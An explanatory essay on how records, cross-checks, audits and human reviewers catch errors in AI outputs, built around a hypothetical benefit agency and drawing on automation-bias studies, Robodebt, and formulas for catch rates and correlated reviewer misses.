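# How records and cross-checking support human oversight of AI outputs

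## Overseeing by expertise and overseeing by records

Human oversight of AI means people noticing when an AI system goes wrong and stepping in. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many governments require it when algorithms are used in decisions about benefits, bail or policing. An organisation can rely on the expertise of whoever looks at the output, or it can set up records, second checks and later audits that should still work even if any one person involved is wrong. Most organisations do both, but they still have to decide how much to spend on each and how far to trust it.

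In a hypothetical example, a housing benefit agency uses an AI system to draft 10,000 decision letters a month. Of these, 200 contain a material error, meaning one that changes what the recipient receives, owes or has to do. One of the 200 tells a tenant to repay 640 euros because the agency paid her March benefit twice, when it actually paid her only once.

Suppose the draft letter, which claims two payments in March, reaches an official with twenty years in the job. She doubts it because payments go out once a month and a double payment takes a manual override, which she has seen perhaps ten times in her career. She holds the letter and calls the payments office. Suppose instead that a short program compares the amount and month in every draft with the agency's payment register. It finds only one March payment and moves the draft to a queue of mismatches, where a clerk in his first week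 can deal with it.

Both routes stop the letter, but they would fail in different circumstances. The official catches the error only if the draft reaches her and she is alert; a colleague might let it through. The program checks every draft the same way, but it compares only amounts and months. If the letter had refused the benefit because the system misread the tenant's lease, the register would have held nothing to compare it with, though the official might still have suspected a mistake.

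*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread over several people and organisations, in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. This definition covers oversight by expertise and oversight by records. A reviewer is a person, or sometimes a second AI model, who checks an AI output. A record is any stored account of a fact or event that someone else can consult later, and a log is a record that software makes automatically as events happen. The payment register is an outside record because the drafting system did not write it and cannot change it.

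A cross-check compares an output, judgment or record with another that was produced separately. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight setups of one language model, GPT-4o, sort about 1,200 British parliamentary questions into policy topics. On 191 questions, all eight picked the same topic and differed from the human coders. Human coders make mistakes too, but eight matching answers from one model are clearly not eight separate judgments. An audit takes place afterwards, when someone who did not produce the outputs examines them, along with the records and procedures.

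Other writers define these terms differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call a measure "control" when it aims to prevent a failure, and use "oversight" mainly for detecting failures, remedying them and creating incentives to avoid the next one. By their definitions, the register comparison is closer to control, because it stops the letter before it goes out. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses "human oversight" even more narrowly, for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. His criticism of human oversight therefore does not cover audits or public review.

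### Three separate questions

The agency may need to know whether a letter is correct, whether the system acted as authorised in producing it, and whether anyone can show either of these things later. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The demand for 640 euros is wrong even if the system stayed within its permissions. The system could also get an amount right after opening a tax file it had no authority to read. Even when a letter is correct and properly produced, the agency may have no evidence to give a tribunal when the tenant appeals a year later.

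Expertise mostly helps an official judge whether a draft is correct. To see which files the system opened while producing it, she needs a log, and to show this to others later, she needs a record that survives. Yorke's own study had this problem. The raw outputs of the original experiment, which covered seventeen setups, disappeared with the cloud environment that stored them. Labels and scores survive for eight setups. Her figures may well be right, but nobody can now go back to the model's replies to check how the software read them.

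A reviewer's signature does not fill that gap either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who handled three hundred proposals a day and approved a set of freezes. The book argues that under European data-protection law the organisation stays accountable whatever the reviewer signs, and that approvals at such a pace are evidence that the oversight design failed. It borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person whose role is to absorb blame for harm they lacked the authority or information to prevent. The book offers this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between those who deploy an AI agent and those who review it.

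### Green's institutional oversight

Green collected 41 policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them only restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can comply by having someone approve the algorithm's decisions without reviewing them. The rest require more, such as real discretion to override the algorithm or an understanding of how it works. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do any of this. He also argues that the arrangement itself makes failure likely. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then they ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

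If that is so, the requirement itself does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts blame to front-line workers. Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false match by the police department's facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green sees the decision to use the system at all as the one that mattered, and no reviewer made it.

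He therefore wants the burden to fall on the agency, before adoption and in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a justification. It has to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses cross a red line that no gain in accuracy can redeem. For the others, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open, rigorous tests:

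- Where the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- Where it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work.
- In the mixed cases people decide by default, and the algorithm comes in only as far as research shows that it improves their decisions.

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must also produce evidence that they can. Green suggests starting with experiments on laypeople, which are quick, then running experiments with practitioners, and continuing to monitor after launch, for example by tracking when staff override the algorithm. In the second stage of his proposal, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the agency's justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has approval. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where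 since 2018 city departments have needed the City Council to discuss surveillance technology in open session and approve it.

For the housing agency, this would mean splitting the task, because working out an overpayment from fixed rules takes little discretion and deciding whether repayment would cause hardship takes a great deal. Before sending any letters, the agency would also have to show in a trial that its officials find enough of the errors to justify relying on their checks.

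The proposal governs the decision to adopt a system more than the daily checking of its outputs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) goes further toward daily checking. It proposes audit units inside agencies to set requirements for each agency's records and determine whether the agency meets them, and a central review for systems with the greatest impact, such as those that deny welfare benefits.

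### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, shares Green's view that the remedy lies in institutional design, though he notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on reviewers' biases. He starts from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies can earn trust because they build distrust into institutions such as elections and courts, so that nobody has to believe a minister is honest. Laux applies this idea to the people who oversee AI, assuming they may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He also distinguishes overseers who can shape a decision before the system issues it, such as an official reviewing a draft, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeals panel.

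From Sztompka's work he derives six principles. The table applies each to the letters, as an illustration, and gives the effect that Laux expects.

| Principle | What it could mean for the letters | Effect on competence | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | The agency tests its officials and explains why they are fit for the task | Positive | Positive |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors rotate, so none has to please the agency to get the next contract | Possibly negative, as auditors lose experience | Positive |
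| Collective decisions | Several officials decide doubtful letters together | Positive but uncertain | Positive |
| Limited powers of institutions | A second audit body can check the first | Positive but uncertain | Positive |
| Justiciability and accountability | The tenant can appeal, and negligent overseers can face liability | Positive | Positive |
| Transparency | The agency publishes how its officials check letters and how well they do | Positive | Positive |

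These are expectations from theory, and Laux measured none of them. Every principle should improve incentives, but the gain in competence is less certain, as collective decisions show. Under the AI Act proposal that he analysed, two people must confirm certain biometric identifications. A second person guards against a corrupt or careless colleague, but two people are almost always too few to improve accuracy by pooling their judgments, so Laux would add a third if accuracy is the aim. Even then, a group can amplify its members' errors.

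Laux is more cautious than Green about evidence. He favours testing overseers where a workable benchmark exists, such as deaths and injuries. People would first have to agree on the right answer to test for fairness, and a written justification can give an illusion of certainty. The agency would face both situations, since a repayment has a correct amount but "hardship" is open to argument. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux described the cheap alternative to testing as handing the overseer two sheets of instructions and ticking a box. He would still prefer to find out whether she follows them, although that is slow and costly.

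### The case for expertise

Accurate records can still be misinterpreted. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that began in 2015, cross-checked records of benefit payments against income tax returns. According to Austaxpolicy, the automatic calculation averaged a person's income over the financial year, treated the gap between that average and the income the person had reported while on benefits as a debt, and reduced human investigation of the discrepancies. For example, someone might earn 24,000 dollars in six months of work, then spend six months on benefits and truthfully report no income. Her average income would be 2,000 dollars a month, so she would wrongly appear to have hidden 12,000 dollars, even though both records were accurate.

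According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University had warned as early as 2017 that the income averaging was flawed, as he recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

Manheim and Homewood point out that reviewing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened. Further review helps when reviewers miss things because they are fallible, but not when they lack the understanding to recognise a type of failure. An agency that moves from expertise to records therefore still needs experts to design the comparison and interpret the mismatches.

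Experts also notice things that no form covers. A comparison can only cover what somebody thought of in advance, and nobody had thought of a misread lease. Green's own scheme depends on this ability to notice the unexpected. He keeps people in charge of decisions that need discretion because officials meet cases that the rules' writers did not foresee.

A whole institution can also fail, including its internal checks. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department concerned, raised reservations about a lack of testing in 2014, when Robodebt was still a proposal. Other public servants felt silenced, and some left. An internal audit unit would have answered to the same leadership. But the case is also a problem for defenders of expertise, because people who knew the work saw trouble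 coming and nobody had to act on what they saw.

Robodebt failed on all three of the questions above. It produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. It was also hard to show later what had happened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found so little direct evidence that it relied heavily on emails, briefs and other documents. Nobody had designed these documents as a safeguard, but they made it possible to explain the harm that other records had helped to cause.

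### What evidence would decide

The housing agency could run a trial to compare the two methods on its own letters. It would plant known errors among real drafts, such as wrong amounts, misread leases and letters to the wrong person. Officials would check one batch from experience, while a similar batch would go through register comparisons and second checks, with the same budget and deadline. The agency would then count how many errors of each kind each method caught, and how many correct letters each held up.

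Expertise would work better if checking a register would miss many of the serious errors and officials could catch them at the normal pace of work, not just in tests. The agency would have reason to prefer records if most errors concerned facts held in an outside record and officials' results varied widely.

The trial would have to be fair to both. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently, and whether they were actually able to change outcomes. Without those conditions, a poor score may only show that the officials were overworked. Likewise, a register comparison by a programmer who does not know the benefit rules would be a poor test of records. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This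 is a better measure than a count of errors, because one wrongful eviction does more harm than many small overpayments.

Even a well-run trial would not show what happens when leaders ignore the queue of mismatches or when an AI system can alter the records. An agency cannot easily stage either situation, so the evidence has to come largely from real failures and from experiments on AI systems.

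## How many errors a single reviewer catches

The simplest safeguard is one person who reads every draft. Her catch rate is the share of wrong drafts she identifies. If an official at the housing agency reads all 10,000 letters each month and catches 70% of the 200 wrong ones, she finds 140 and misses 60. The 70% is an assumption and may be generous, since specialists in some experiments caught fewer than half of a machine's errors.

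Overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors a reviewer catches. An official who approved every draft unread would be right about 98% of them but have a catch rate of zero. If she rejected every draft, her catch rate would be 100%, but she would hold up 9,800 correct letters. The agency therefore needs to know both how many errors a reviewer catches and how many correct letters she stops.

### Automation bias

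Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against the available evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The official makes an error of commission if she approves the demand for 640 euros while the payment history on her screen shows a single payment. She makes an error of omission if the system normally flags doubtful leases and she approves a misread one because it has no flag.

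Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where a biopsy or years of follow-up can show who was right. In the best-known experiment on errors of commission, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

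| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have graded those 12 images unaided. Some of the images may have been hard to grade. The readings also had no consequences for any patient.

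A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 provides the missing comparison for errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers first interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The final analysis covered 60 cases. On cancers the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked at these images slightly less closely than they had without the tool.

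False marks did not have this effect. When the tool had marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when they worked alone. A reader can check a false mark and dismiss it, but nothing prompts her to look again at what the tool left unmarked. The study was a small pilot, but it suggests that an agency should worry at least as much about the letters its system does not flag as about the ones it flags wrongly.

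Language models give their advice as text, which is closer to the agency's situation. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning such models. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

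*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Use of the model was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians' AI training did not prevent flawed advice from lowering their scores, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect.

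A larger trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. Half the physicians were told how accurate the model was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight. The trial does not separate the effect of the accuracy information from that of the traffic light.

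Reviewers may catch more errors in real work than in the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which specialists saw real patients, some of whom had first used a chatbot. The researchers tested whether an automatic classifier could tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and it did hardly better than chance. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the comparison did not measure what share of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

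Deference may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell similarly in both cases. If reviewers also defer to human experts, telling them to distrust AI addresses only part of the problem.

### Time pressure, rare errors and fluent text

An agency official works under different conditions from a volunteer in an experiment. She has a queue to clear, most of the drafts are fine, and all of them read well. There are good reasons to expect each condition to lower the share of errors she catches, but the direct evidence is limited.

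*Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* notes that the same examiner's detection rate can vary by more than 10% with time pressure, fatigue, sedation and the type of patient. This figure does not separate the effect of time pressure from the others. The registry entry for the Qazi trial, as reproduced by MedPath, also lists time constraints and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial gave everyone the same 75 minutes and so could not test this.

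How long a check takes probably matters as much as the deadline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. At the agency, the official can check in a moment whether a payment went out in March, but to check how the system read a lease, she has to read the lease herself. As the queue grows, she will probably drop the slower checks first, so her catch rate will fall mainly for errors that only careful reading would find.

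Rare errors are hard to study because an experiment needs enough errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong, and half the recommendations in the flawed arm of the Qazi trial contained errors. Sánchez therefore warns against reading the mammography figures as estimates for routine screening. The agency's error rate is also much lower than in either experiment, at 2% of drafts.

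The real catch rate could be lower or higher than in the laboratory. A radiologist who sees the machine fail several times in an hour has reason to become suspicious, while an official who sees 49 good drafts for every bad one learns that checking rarely finds an error. But a researcher's planted errors may also be more deceptive than a working system's ordinary mistakes. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger, and an agency can find out only by measuring the catch rate when errors are about as frequent as in its own work.

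Fluent text poses a similar problem. Bad wording can prompt a reviewer to check a letter again, but a language model can write a wrong decision as smoothly as a right one. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent and confident wording makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies in the review tested this directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern, citing papers that rest on opinion and surveys. To test it, researchers would have to give reviewers the same wrong advice in both polished and clumsy prose.

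According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a system's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. An explanation of why the tenant owes 640 euros would presumably mention the second payment in March, and the official might take that detail as confirmation.

Even when a reviewer suspects an error in a draft, she may approve it anyway, and then her suspicion does not help the tenant. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, points out that operators may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who had the final say over a system that scored suspects' risk of reoffending but frequently followed its recommendation.

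### What expertise adds

The case for experts is stronger than the low scores in the mammography experiment suggest, because experience made little difference except when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The very experienced radiologists did less than three percentage points better than the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was right, but graded more than twice as many images correctly when it was wrong.

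If the two groups' results carried over to the agency's 200 errors, which is a large assumption, the very experienced group would find 91 and the inexperienced group about 40. An organisation could easily overlook this difference, because with errors in only 2% of cases, as at the agency, the groups' overall accuracy would differ by about three points. A manager might then conclude that experience is not worth paying for.

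*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI outputs. But experienced reviewers can make the same mistake. The readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*, and they missed most of the cancers that the tool had missed.

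More experienced people do not always perform better at the task itself. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that compared doctors who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies with doctors who had done more. Before either group used AI, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations and the experienced ones in 28.3%. The less experienced doctors may have inspected the bowel more carefully or overestimated the size of what they saw, and the two groups had somewhat different patients. Whatever the reason, an agency would be unwise to rely on years in the job instead of measuring catch rates.

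Whether experts outperform the AI they oversee depends on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested physicians on complex written cases, with and without access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez's summary, the 50 physicians' median score was barely higher with GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its successors are stronger.

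Results were more favourable in a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, also described by Sánchez. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests that the two trials may differ because a radiologist can inspect a marked spot quickly, while a doctor verifying a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Neither trial tested this explanation. It would fit the letters, where a wrong amount is quick to check, like a marked spot, but a judgment about hardship takes more reasoning to verify, like a diagnosis.

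An expert who is less accurate than the system can still be a useful reviewer, as long as her disagreement alone doesn't change the output. Suppose the official would get 5% of letters wrong if she wrote them herself, compared with the system's 2%. She still catches 140 of its 200 errors. But if she also disagreed with 5% of the 9,800 correct drafts and rewrote them, she would introduce 490 new errors. With the 60 errors she missed, the agency would send 550 wrong letters instead of 200. If her objection only sends the letter for a further check, those 490 cases take staff time, but the tenants still get correct letters.

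Even an expert reviewer cannot see some failures when working alone. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. An official who reads one letter at a time would likewise struggle to notice if the system refused slightly too many applications from one kind of tenancy.

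### Loss of skill after routine use

An official who spends her days approving drafts no longer writes decisions herself, and she may become worse at judging them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a similar decline in skill at four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. After that, whether a doctor had the AI's help depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after.

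The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Detection fell after the AI was introduced, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the study is observational and cannot show that the AI caused the fall. After the introduction, the date determined whether a patient was examined with or without AI, but nobody assigned patients to the earlier or later period. The study also had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked without AI throughout, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed.

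The later group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. The association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what doctors find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods.

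Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using an AI polyp detector. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly, as a group, from their starting point. Of the six experienced doctors, three had got worse and three had improved.

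Both results may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss might fade once doctors stop using the tool. Even a temporary loss would matter to the housing agency, which needs its official's judgment while the system is running. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did few examinations in the final phase, and the trial counted polyps by size, which is a less well-validated measure than counting adenomas.

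The agency can watch for a decline before researchers settle the question. It could regularly give officials a few cases with no draft attached and compare their decisions with the ones they made in earlier months. Sánchez proposes evaluating such tests of unassisted competence, and how often reviewers disagree with the system, as safety indicators.

### Measuring a catch rate with seeded errors

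The agency cannot calculate its official's catch rate from ordinary work, because it sees only the errors she catches. It can estimate the rate from the share of seeded errors she flags. Someone else prepares drafts with known errors, mixes them into her queue and keeps a list of them where she cannot see it. A block in the mailing system stops these drafts from reaching tenants.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many errors the agency plants. If the official catches a share *p* of *n* seeded errors, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a measured catch rate of 70%, this gives:

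| Seeded errors | Plausible catch rate | Real errors left, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% to 90% | 20 to 100 |
| 100 | 61% to 79% | 42 to 78 |
| 320 | 65% to 75% | 50 to 70 |

With twenty seeded errors, the agency could identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but it would learn little about whether a reviewer who catches 70% is good enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 60%, it would need about 350 seeded errors for each reviewer. If it pools the results of a whole team, it will learn the team's average sooner but not which reviewers are struggling.

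Planting many errors at once also changes what the agency is measuring. Adding 320 wrong drafts to a month's letters would raise the share of errors from 2% to 5%, and the official might notice the increase. Planting 40 a month would keep the share below 2.5%, but the measurement would take eight months, during which her skill or the system could change.

The errors must also resemble the system's own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study of six breast radiologists in which investigators shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making each wrong but believable. The equivalent for the agency would be a plausible misreading of a lease. If someone only changes the amount in a finished letter, it will contradict the calculation above it, and the official will find the error too easily. A better method is to give the drafting system a lease with one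 altered clause, let it write the whole letter, and then put that letter in the queue with the original lease.

Past complaints and successful appeals can suggest errors to include in a test, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed. A test built entirely from them will tend to overstate the share of errors a reviewer catches. Experts in the benefit rules can add errors that tenants are unlikely to spot, such as a payment slightly below what the law allows.

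The catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the agency plants 50 wrong amounts and 50 misread leases, and the official catches 45 of the first and 25 of the second. Her overall catch rate is 70%. But if four fifths of real errors are misread leases, she will catch only 58% of real errors overall and leave 84 wrong letters a month instead of 60. The agency should report a catch rate for each kind of error and weight the rates by each kind's share of real errors. It can estimate those shares from a sample of letters checked after release.

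Reviewers who know about the test may behave differently. In the study of six radiologists, the investigators did not tell them about the altered recommendations. An employer would find it hard to keep such a test secret for long, and staff who discovered it might feel that management had set a trap. If the agency instead announces a test week, the official will probably read more carefully than usual, and the result will be closer to her best performance than to her normal one.

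A reasonable compromise is to tell officials that the queue always contains a few seeded errors, without saying which drafts contain them. Officials then can't save their attention for a test week. Knowing about the errors may also make them more careful with every letter. That is welcome, but it means the agency should not assume that the measured catch rate still holds if it stops planting errors to save money.

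## Adding a second reviewer

An official who catches 70% of the agency's 200 monthly errors lets 60 wrong letters go out. Suppose a colleague reads the same drafts and also catches 70% of the errors. If he finds 70% of the 60 she missed, 18 remain. But he may do worse on those 60, because the errors she missed are probably harder to spot. If both skim long leases, he will miss many of the same misreadings she did.

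### The chance that both miss an error

Call each reviewer's miss rate *q*, which is 0.3 here. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both miss a given error is *q*². The error correlation, *r*, measures how far the real figure exceeds this. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to whether she missed an error and whether he did. If *P* is the chance that both miss it, then

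*r* = (*P* − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

The numerator is the excess over chance. The denominator is the largest excess possible, because *P* cannot be greater than *q*, and *q* − *q*² equals *q*(1 − *q*). Rearranging gives

*P* = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

With *r* = 0, *P* is 0.09 and the pair misses 18 of the 200 errors. With *r* = 0.5, *P* is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195 and the pair misses 39. With *r* = 1, the pair misses 60, the same number as one reviewer working alone.

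The same formula applies if the colleague copies her verdict on a share *r* of the letters and judges the rest independently. The chance that both miss an error is then *q* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*), which equals *P*. A correlation of 0.5 therefore makes a shared miss as likely as if he copied her verdict on half the letters.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still have correlated misses because some errors are harder to see. Suppose 100 of the 200 errors are wrong amounts, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 100 are misread leases, which each catches half the time. If their misses are independent within each kind, they will both miss 1 wrong amount and 25 misread leases, so 26 errors remain instead of 18, and *r* is about 0.19.

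The agency can estimate *r* by giving both reviewers the same seeded errors. If each misses 30 out of 100, about 9 errors missed by both would suggest a correlation near 0, and about 20 would suggest 0.5. With counts this small, the estimate will be rough. When the reviewers' miss rates, *q*₁ and *q*₂, differ, the formula becomes *P* = *q*₁*q*₂ + *r* × √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) × *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).

### Estimating the errors nobody found

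Two reviews of the same letters also make it possible to estimate how many errors remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch, tag and release some, then see what share of a second catch has tags.

In the agency's case, the official and her colleague each find 140 errors, and 98 of these are the same. He has therefore found 98 of her 140, or 70%. If he found the same share of all errors, his 140 are 70% of the total, so the total is 200. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap: 140 × 140 / 98 = 200. Together they have found 182 different errors, and the resulting estimate of 18 remaining errors is correct.

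The calculation assumes that he is no more likely to find an error she found than one she missed. If *r* is 0.5, they share 119 errors, and the estimated total falls to 140 × 140 / 119, or about 165. Together they have found 161, so they conclude that about 4 remain, when 39 actually do.

| Error correlation | Errors both find | Errors found in total | Estimated total | Errors they think remain | Errors that do remain |
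|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 182 | 200 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 111 | 169 | 177 | 8 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 119 | 161 | 165 | 4 | 39 |
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 0 | 60 |

Two reviewers may turn up nearly the same list of errors because both are thorough or because both have the same blind spots, and the lists alone don't show which. A manager will naturally find the overlap reassuring in either case. When the reviewers share blind spots, they can miss more errors while believing they have missed fewer.

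The agency can correct part of the problem by making a separate estimate for each kind of error. In the example with two kinds of error, the reviewers share 81 wrong amounts and 25 misread leases. A single combined estimate gives about 185 errors, but separate estimates give 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 for the amounts and 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 for the leases, both of which are correct. This works only where the agency knows what makes errors hard to find and can sort them accordingly. It doesn't correct for errors that both officials miss because they picked up the same misunderstanding of the law in a training course. The agency should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum whenever it suspects a positive correlation, and compare it with the result of a seeded test.

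### Crews and nurses

Two people checking together do not always catch more errors than one person alone. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

Her report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They knew that these instruments were always right and that the aid was not. On average, participants overlooked 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

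If the two members of a pair had watched independently and each had overlooked about 31% of the events, the pair should have overlooked fewer than 10%, or about 0.6 of the six. A difference that large would very probably have shown up with 48 pairs and 48 individuals. The events were not hard to see either, since people without an automated aid in another experiment in the report overlooked only 0.18 of six on average. More likely, the aid influenced both members of the pair in the same way, or each left the watching to the other.

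The design also made the second person less useful. Only the student in the pilot's role could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for other duties. Skitka mentions a parallel simulation in which pilots working in pairs also showed automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. Training that explained the two kinds of automation error did help the students. Those who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, though they overlooked just as many unannounced events. Merely telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference.

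Hospitals have used second checks for much longer, and many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies of the practice, only three of them of good quality. One of the three showed a significant reduction in errors, another showed none, and the third reported only how often nurses performed the check. No study examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

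*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that did favour a second check. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. An independent second nurse who caught 70% of the errors left by the first would have reduced the rate by 70%.

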